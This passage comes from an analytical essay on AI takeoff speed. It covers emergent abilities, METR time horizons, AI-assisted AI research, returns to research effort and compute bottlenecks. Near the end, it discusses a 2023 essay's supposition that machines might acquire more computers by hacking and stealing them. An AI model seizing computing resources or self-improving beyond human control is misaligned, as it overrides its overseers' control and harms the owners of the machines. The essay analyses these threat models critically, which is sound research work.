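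Yudkowsky won the bet because Christiano underestimated the pace of progress, but the progress was gradual, as Christiano had described, rather than a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems on a difficulty scale used by the coach of the American team. The five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30. The sixth was rated 50, and no AI found even the right final answer. Epoch AI concluded that the models had mainly become more reliable. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* also placed the result at the end of a series of mathematics tests whose problems took the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes each.

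### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The best-known evidence for jumps comes from research on training larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, mostly adding and subtracting three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero as training computation increased by several orders of magnitude, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

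Another test requires a model to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with much the same design and about eight times the computation. Some techniques also began to work only with more computation. For example, asking a model to reason step by step did not improve its answers to mathematics problems until training had used about 10²³ operations. A method that is useless with one model may therefore work well with the next, which matters when predicting what agents will be able to do.

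In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the researcher's choice of score. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, its score can stay at zero for a long time while its answers improve. Quanta Magazine reported that when the researchers scored addition by how many digits were correct instead, progress looked gradual and predictable.

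*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general mechanism in a formula. Let a model's underlying skill z rise steadily with its scale s:

z = a log s + b.

If a test records a pass only when z is above a threshold τ, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at τ even though z does not jump.

The calculation that helps to explain AutoGPT's failures gives a less extreme version. For a task of 20 steps in which a single mistake ruins the result, it comes to this:

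| Success at each step | Average number of steps right, out of 20 | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Measured by correct steps, the model is already good in the fourth row and only slightly better in the last, yet over the same rows it goes from failing nearly every task to finishing most of them.

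Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make many small improvements look like one large one. On six of their tasks, they found that small models gave rising probability to the right answer even while their test scores were still flat. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which do not require a long answer in which every part is correct.

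Later experiments support the view that sudden gains are not just an effect of how tests are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two large multiple-choice examinations with continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Performance stayed flat on every measure until the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level, and then improved on all of them. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to set them up and train them. On an addition test with numbers longer than those in training, the models' results formed separate clusters, even under a continuous score.

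So a jump in a pass-or-fail score is poor evidence of a jump in the model's underlying ability, but some jumps remain when the scoring changes. The reply from Schaeffer and colleagues is also less reassuring than it sounds, because success in the real world is often all or nothing too. A 20-step break-in to a computer system fails if the intruder gets only 18 steps right, so improving from 90% to 99% per step means attacks that usually failed now usually succeed.

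The partial score could give a warning if somebody has chosen the right one beforehand and keeps measuring it. This is easy for a three-digit sum but much harder for a task like running a fraud or taking over a company's network, where nobody knows exactly which steps a model will use. Even where Wei and colleagues saw the probabilities improve steadily, they could not use this to predict the scale at which the test score would rise.

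### The record since GPT-4

The most widely cited measure of progress in agents is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take on each of a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve of the model's success rate against human working time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can replace a person for that long.

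| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, against 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time. One of the larger steps, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, took the horizon from 320 minutes to about 12 hours in under three months. That is a little more than one doubling, which is fast but roughly in line with the trend.

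The 20-step example helps to explain how a horizon can grow this fast without any jump. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, the number of steps at which its chance of finishing falls to one half is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln p ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − p).

If steps succeed independently and any error ends the task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% per step, that length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. This calculation is only a rough guide to real agents, but cutting the error rate by the same proportion at regular intervals is enough to produce the exponential growth that METR measures.

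METR's measurements have become less certain as models have become more capable. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The values above for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from before the correction. In May it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI began releasing in September. The time horizon therefore cannot show whether ability has jumped since the spring.

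The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare GPT-4 with much later models because it combines scores from many different tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 142.3 with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 9 points a year over the first interval, 12 over the second and 16 over the third. Epoch AI's own trend line, which uses many more models, has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Progress sped up in 2024, but no single model since then stands far above the trend line.

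Scores on individual tests can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the environments. The best model scored 0.5% at first. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

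That rise may be the middle of a smooth curve rather than a jump. If we treat the score as a success rate, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September. They rose by a factor of about 3.0 a month over the first interval and 2.7 a month over the second. Three points from different companies' models don't establish a law, but they show no sudden acceleration. Test designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test nearly always start close to zero, which makes the later climb look dramatic.

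The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the scaffolding it uses to compare models on equal terms. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The 37-point gap came entirely from the software around the model. Anyone who compared the March score with the 99.9% would mistake part of the scaffolding's effect for progress in models.

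### Smooth totals, sudden skills

The steady index and the experiments on sudden abilities are compatible. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how single skills appear during training. It used Pythia, a family of small models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. Each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), had ten versions that started from different random values.

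One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. For most of training, a typical model gave the right digit almost no probability. The probability then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Models of the same size learned the skill at widely different times, and some of the smallest never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten versions of each of the two largest sizes learned it.

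Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to attention, the part of the network that determines which earlier words or digits influence the next one. Before the jump, the relevant parts spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, some attended to the previous digit and others to the place where the sequence had occurred before. When the researchers copied 16 of these later attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the missing ability appeared at once. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model, because the probability itself jumped, which pass-or-fail scoring can't explain. But the models were tiny by current standards and the skills very simple, so the experiment doesn't show that hacking or research ability would arrive in the same way.

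Averaging hides sudden jumps in individual skills. If an index counted 100 skills, and each arrived all at once at a random time over two years, the index would usually rise by two to six points a month, and by about four on average. Its graph would be a slightly uneven slope with no visible jumps.

The index rises smoothly only if models gain the skills independently. If most of the skills depended on one missing ingredient, models would gain them together when developers found it, and the index would jump. Yudkowsky means something close to this by a core of general intelligence, so the index partly tests his view. It has not jumped in three and a half years and several generations of models. Developers could still find such an ingredient, but so far overall ability has fit the gradualist expectation better.

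The same evidence is much less reassuring about any particular skill. An index can cover only what people have thought to test, and gaining one dangerous skill out of a hundred would raise it by only one point. Steady growth can also affect most people suddenly. Yudkowsky Contra Christiano describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better test score, but when it goes from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, society changes completely.

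### Does learning from human text stop at human level?

One argument for gradual progress applies specifically to language models. A 2023 essay on their future points out that such a model first learns to continue text that people have written. More data and computation make it a better approximation of human writing, but human writing is still what it approximates. On this view, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 partly because there was still human knowledge left to absorb. Progress should slow somewhere near the level of the best human writing, so extrapolating the trend from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far beyond that level would be a mistake. The writer therefore expected several years of rapid change before anything more extreme, while others feared it would take only weeks or months.

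The argument usefully corrects the idea that human ability is just another point on the line. But even for models that only imitate people, the limit it sets is looser than it seems. One model can absorb the writing of specialists in every field, which no person can, and it works faster than any of them and in many copies. Predicting a text well may also take more understanding than its writer had. A person can report the result of an experiment after seeing it, but a model would need to understand the experiment to predict the result. The essay partly allows for both points, noting that a fast system with human-level ability could transform the world and that a perfect predictor of human writing might contain knowledge that people lack.

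Reinforcement learning is the more serious difficulty, because it rewards success whether or not the answer resembles anything a person wrote. If a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the code a model writes, training can reward solutions that are better than a human's, so human level is no longer a natural stopping place. The essay also predicted that training on clear measures of success would push models to human level and beyond in software relatively early, but that it probably would not soon work for open-ended tasks like building a profitable company.

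Since 2024 the leading models have relied heavily on this kind of training, so the imitation argument describes only the first stage of their training. Epoch AI's index began rising faster at about the time a pure theory of imitation would have predicted a slowdown. The Olympiad result extends the point a little, to written proofs, which are harder to check automatically than numbers. Epoch AI regarded the models' reliability on such proofs as the real achievement of that contest, at least for problems of moderate difficulty.

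Imitation may still limit models on tasks where success takes years to judge or people disagree about what it is, because developers have few clear rewards to train on. Ability should then rise fastest where a computer can check the work. That includes much of AI engineering, where a computer can measure whether a program runs faster, and breaking into computers, where it can check whether an attempt gained access.

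## Could models speed up the making of their successors?

The third assumption is that models speed up the making of their successors. The natural place to test this is AI engineering, where agents already have broad control of tools. The assumption requires each generation of models to help developers more than the last, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Saving developers some time is not enough, because faster computers have done that for decades.

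### The loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how this could happen. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They concentrate on software, because a company can put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture. If the company's stock of computers stays the same, the loop has three steps:

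1. The company uses its newest model as a researcher. A better model can do more of the work, and do it faster, which amounts to extra research labour.
2. That labour finds better algorithms, training data and code. The company might learn, for example, to train a model of the same ability with half the computation.
3. The company uses the saving to train a better model or to run more copies of the existing one. Either way it has more research labour, and returns to the first step.

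The amount of labour could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. On research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens each. If a model were as good as an expert and cost no more to run than today's models, those computers could therefore do the daily work of

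10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers.

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but the leading companies now employ only thousands of researchers. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to free all those computers, and no current model is an expert at every part of the job.

Loops of this kind are common. Engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips, and chip design didn't accelerate out of their control, partly because people still did much of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because models could take over nearly all of the work, so that each improvement would speed up almost the whole process.

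### Returns to research effort

Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists measure this by the returns to research effort, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If A is software efficiency and R is cumulative effort, A is proportional to Rʳ.

Suppose that models do all the research, that the number of computers is fixed, and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. To double A, they must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the previous doubling also gave the company twice as much research labour. Dividing the extra effort by the extra labour gives

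next doubling time ÷ previous doubling time = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate. The table shows what happens for values of r above and below 1 if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the current pace.

| r | Each doubling time, as a multiple of the previous one | First four doublings, in months |
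|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5, 6.1, 8.2, 11.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.5, 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 4.5, 3.2, 2.3, 1.7 |

In the first row, machines design better machines without human help, but each improvement takes longer than the last. So fully automating AI research does not guarantee acceleration, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out in reply to Good.

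### Weeks, then days, then hours

In the moratorium essay's timetable, each generation takes roughly a seventh of the time of the one before. No value of r in the table shortens a single doubling by that much. But a new generation can be several doublings better than the last. If each generation multiplies software efficiency by G, the ratio between their times is G^(1/r − 1), and setting this to one seventh gives

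G = 7^(r ÷ (r − 1)).

At r = 1.9, each generation has to be about 61 times as efficient as the one before. At r = 1.2, it has to be 7⁶, or 117,649, times as efficient. If r is 1 or less, no efficiency gain between generations is large enough.

At the current pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a 61-fold gain would take more than two years and a 117,649-fold gain more than six. The same pace gives about a sevenfold gain over the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. With sevenfold gains, each generation would take about 39% as long as the previous one at r = 1.9, and 72% at r = 1.2. Progress would still accelerate, but much less sharply than in the essay.

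We can also ask how long the essay's first step would take. If research starts at the current pace and the doublings then shorten as the formula predicts, the first three generations of the required size take these times:

| r | Efficiency gain per generation | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 117,649 times | 3 years | 5 months | 3 weeks |
| 1.9 | 61 times | 14 months | 2 months | 9 days |

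So at r = 1.9 the recipe's overall pattern is possible, but its starting pace is much too fast. Research would have to go about 20 times as fast from the outset for the first generation to arrive in 21 days, or about 50 times as fast at r = 1.2. A workforce of millions of expert models might achieve that only if they could all work usefully at once and had enough computers for their experiments.

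Compared with the essay, the formula makes a fast takeoff more likely by assuming that models do all the research from the start, and less likely by assuming that the supply of computers stays fixed. Both assume that improvements keep coming at the same rate of return. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

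### Estimating r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published the main estimates with Epoch AI in 2025. They compared past gains in efficiency with the growth of research effort in three subfields of AI, measuring effort by the number of different people who had published papers in each. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all values at which progress would accelerate. But the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

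The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly over the same years and some software improvements only pay off when a model trains with a great deal of it. For example, if efficiency doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r would be 1.5. But if two of those six doublings required more computers, r for a company with a fixed supply would be 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the acceleration would disappear. These figures are invented, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge the bias.

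Other errors could lead estimates to understate the speedup. Most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, such as better scaffolding. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary researchers, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. The count of authors could skew estimates in either direction, depending on who is considered part of the field.

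Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed as high and nothing else held research back. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their calculation also uses λ, which describes how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the simple formula above corresponds to λ = 1.

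Averaged over the three subfields, the estimates give λ = 1.40 and r of about 1.39. This λ is surprisingly high because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas one would expect them to duplicate some of each other's work, as Chan and colleagues say. With the same r, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ = 1, and 44 months if λ = 0.5. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how soon anyone would notice depends just as much on λ, which is hardly better known than r.

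Chan and colleagues present all this as preliminary. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to a software-driven intelligence explosion, consistent with the existing evidence, and that the stakes justify preparing for one. The estimates support this conclusion if it means that nobody can rule the pathway out, but the intervals are too wide for anyone to call the pathway likely based on r alone.

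### How much of the research do models do?

The formula describes full automation, which no company has reached. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The amount of code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster research went, since models may produce more code than the work needs and writing code is only part of research.

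Anthropic's other measure, the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", is more relevant to this question. Claude leads work if it completes it with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% in March 2026 to 26% five months later. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% figure is open to doubt, but the increase is harder to dismiss unless the raters became much more lenient over that period.

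OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that agents now do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, gives a more modest picture of what agents can do alone:

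| Research tasks at OpenAI | Completed by agents on their own, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| needing 2 to 4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| needing 4 to 8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

An intern that handles tasks of several days evidently needs a lot of help along the way. Success also varies with the task. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those for launching one and 25% of those for writing the software that runs finished models.

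OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team of ten is willing to become a team of six rather than lose its agents, each person with agents must be worth at least 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, people without them. That is a substantial gain, but far short of what the figures for code might suggest. (Researchers may of course be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, even in a survey.)

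Agents do worst when nobody has defined the task for them. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An attempt at one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models now exist. However, Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that chose its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, though at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower.

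OpenAI rates its models on AI self-improvement because, according to its *Preparedness Framework*, such abilities could create new challenges for human control as well as speed up useful work. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* placed none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the level OpenAI calls High. On 17 November 2026, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. The related model GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level.

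In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz lists the five tests behind the decision. In one, the model reads the code and records of failed OpenAI experiments and looks for the cause. In another, it writes a small program to run faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip. The others ask it to shorten the training of a small language model, improve a finished model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine learning problems. These are real parts of AI research, and Mowshowitz notes a very large jump on the training-speed test. But each task comes with a clear goal and a score, so the rating is better evidence that models can carry out research than that they can choose what is worth researching. Choosing what to research is roughly where Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

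### Is progress actually faster?

The most direct test is whether models are improving faster than they used to. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying this question using Anthropic's internal data, with access to the scores of unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

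METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, that estimate means the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra AI help, instead of 1.9 times.

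Lorica also reports that the estimate behind the doubling ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That lower figure fits the steady trend in the best score across all companies. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on the index, so part of its faster progress may have come from catching up. He still thinks the acceleration is real. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that the released models alone could be explained by a single step up with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this explanation untenable.

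Outsiders cannot check the case in full, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the removal, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

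Anthropic has been slower to declare a doubling. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. In early November the company told prospective investors only that it "may imminently meet" its definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) believes METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold, although the risk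 of catastrophe from them was low.

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee expressing a personal view accepts most of these facts but disputes what people infer from them. The writer calls it weak recursion when a technology is an important input to making more of itself. For example, iron tools helped people make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and builds its successor alone. On this view, METR found good evidence of weak recursion but almost none of strong recursion, since people presumably still define the well-specified tasks. The writer adds that companies have enormously increased the computing power they use to run models, as opposed to training them, so the speed-up may depend on money as much as on the models' ability.

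Computing power matters because an acceleration that a company has to keep funding stops when the money runs out. The distinction between weak and strong recursion resolves less than it seems to, because the loop can work even if people still contribute. The loop depends on whether each improvement makes a bigger one possible.

### Would the acceleration keep itself going?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that question with present-day numbers instead of assuming full automation. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if companies stopped adding people and computers. Their condition multiplies three effects around the loop:

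(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from better models) × (better models gained from efficiency) > 1.

They use 1 for the first effect because software efficiency has risen in proportion to the staff and computers devoted to improving it, all of which have roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on how a model's score on Epoch AI's index rises with the computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation goes with about 15 more points, and they assume that a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the score by the same amount.

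The second effect is the one they could not find a good estimate for, so they solve for the value it would need:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

To sustain the acceleration, one additional index point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. A model one point better would then raise research effort by 15%, which would in time raise efficiency by 15% and make the next model about one point better. If the gain per point is smaller, each round adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out unless someone supplies more people or computers.

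To see how close the companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models 16 points apart. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points to Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

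The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it covers only human work, while research also requires computers for experiments. One estimate puts human work at a third of the cost of developing a model. If it accounts for the same share of research input, making people four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point. However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

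The 15% threshold is no more certain. It depends on efficiency having grown in step with effort, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of yearly efficiency gains ranging from 1.5 to 10 times. If effort triples each year, as before, a tenfold yearly gain would lower the threshold to 7%, and a gain of 2.5 times would raise it to 18%. Replacing their first effect with Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which measure much the same thing, gives thresholds between 8% and 13%. Because 9% is above the lowest of these, the conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself could be wrong even if the 9% is right.

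A second way of estimating the missing number supports their conclusion more strongly. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running models by a measure of the extent to which better models can substitute for more copies. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3, so for the estimate to reach 0.15, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running models. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, though it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

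METR's assessment has since added a higher productivity figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling works out to 15% per point if the two models are five points apart, and 7% if they are ten points apart. The latest gain would therefore exceed the threshold of Cunningham and colleagues if the gap is small.

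But the 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence. If employees were 12 times as productive and nothing else limited research, Anthropic's models should be improving far more than twice as fast. Either employees overestimate how much the models help them, or much of the extra work goes into things that matter little, or something other than labour limits research.

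## What could slow that loop, and how fast would it run?

Apart from labour, the most likely bottleneck in AI research is computing power. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computers as well as people. A company that gained millions of automated researchers overnight would have no more computers than the day before, and it would need some of them to run the researchers, leaving fewer for experiments.

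### Computers for experiments

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, computers and researchers are substitutes, and a team short of computers can make do with cleverer designs and smaller tests. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon have little to do. With K for computing power, L for research labour and equal weights on both, the usual formula for research output F is

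F = [½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

F = 2 ÷ (1/K + 1/L).

If K and L both start at 1, F is 1. As L grows, 1/L shrinks towards zero and F rises towards 2, so even unlimited researchers would at most double the output. Other values of σ give very different results:

| Researchers, with computers fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.8 | Output at σ = 2 |
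|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 5.3 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 | 8.3 | 266 |
| unlimited | 2 | 16 | unlimited |

At σ = 0.8, computers and researchers are still complements, but output can rise to as much as sixteen times its original level. So finding that they are complements would rule out endless acceleration, but not dangerous acceleration.

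*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ. In its model, if σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better. In that case, human researchers would eventually set one off without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should have responded by using far more computing per researcher. If w is pay and p is the price of computing, a company that minimises its costs will choose

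ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + a constant,

so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The slope came out at 2.58. When computing became half as expensive relative to pay, in other words, companies used about six times as much of it per researcher. This makes the two strong substitutes.

The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading models grow, each nearly full-scale experiment needs more computers, so a company with far more computers than before may still be able to run only a few. After allowing for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

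Neither number deserves much confidence. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the computing used for training, for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so the second method had little chance of detecting a company that traded experiments for people. They acknowledge that this method's estimate could be badly wrong. Allowing for the size of training runs also changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first method were correct. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the first method's estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to count as complements, although they describe all their checks as giving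 qualitatively similar results.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve this. A fixed ability to extrapolate would not be enough. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many, but it gets that gain only once. More efficient algorithms don't solve this either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion. Automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, and nobody has measured whether they would.

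The 2023 moratorium essay avoids the problem by assuming that people and machines together would buy more computers or steal them by hacking. More computers would help, but they wouldn't make improvements easier to find, so one commenter was right to object that being able to afford the next model doesn't produce a takeoff.

Buying more computers is also slow. The computing power devoted to improving AI software has roughly tripled each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about two years. New chips and data centres take years to build, so a company in a hurry can mostly just outbid other users for existing machines or take machines away from its own customers. Theft on the necessary scale is harder still. To double a leading company's computing power, a thief would have to take over as many machines as the company owns without the machines' owners noticing. Scattered stolen machines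 also cannot handle large training runs well, because these need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. They would be better suited to running copies of a finished model, which would mainly supply more automated researchers, and the company would already have plenty of those.

### Work that resists automation

Even with enough computers, some of the work may stay at human speed. If that is 10% of the original work, and models do the other 90% s times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

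1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s).

With s = 10 the factor is 5.3, with s = 100 it is 9.2, and with infinitely fast models it is 10. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It may partly explain why Anthropic employees rated themselves 12 times as productive while models improved only about twice as fast as before. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research would go almost exactly twice as fast.

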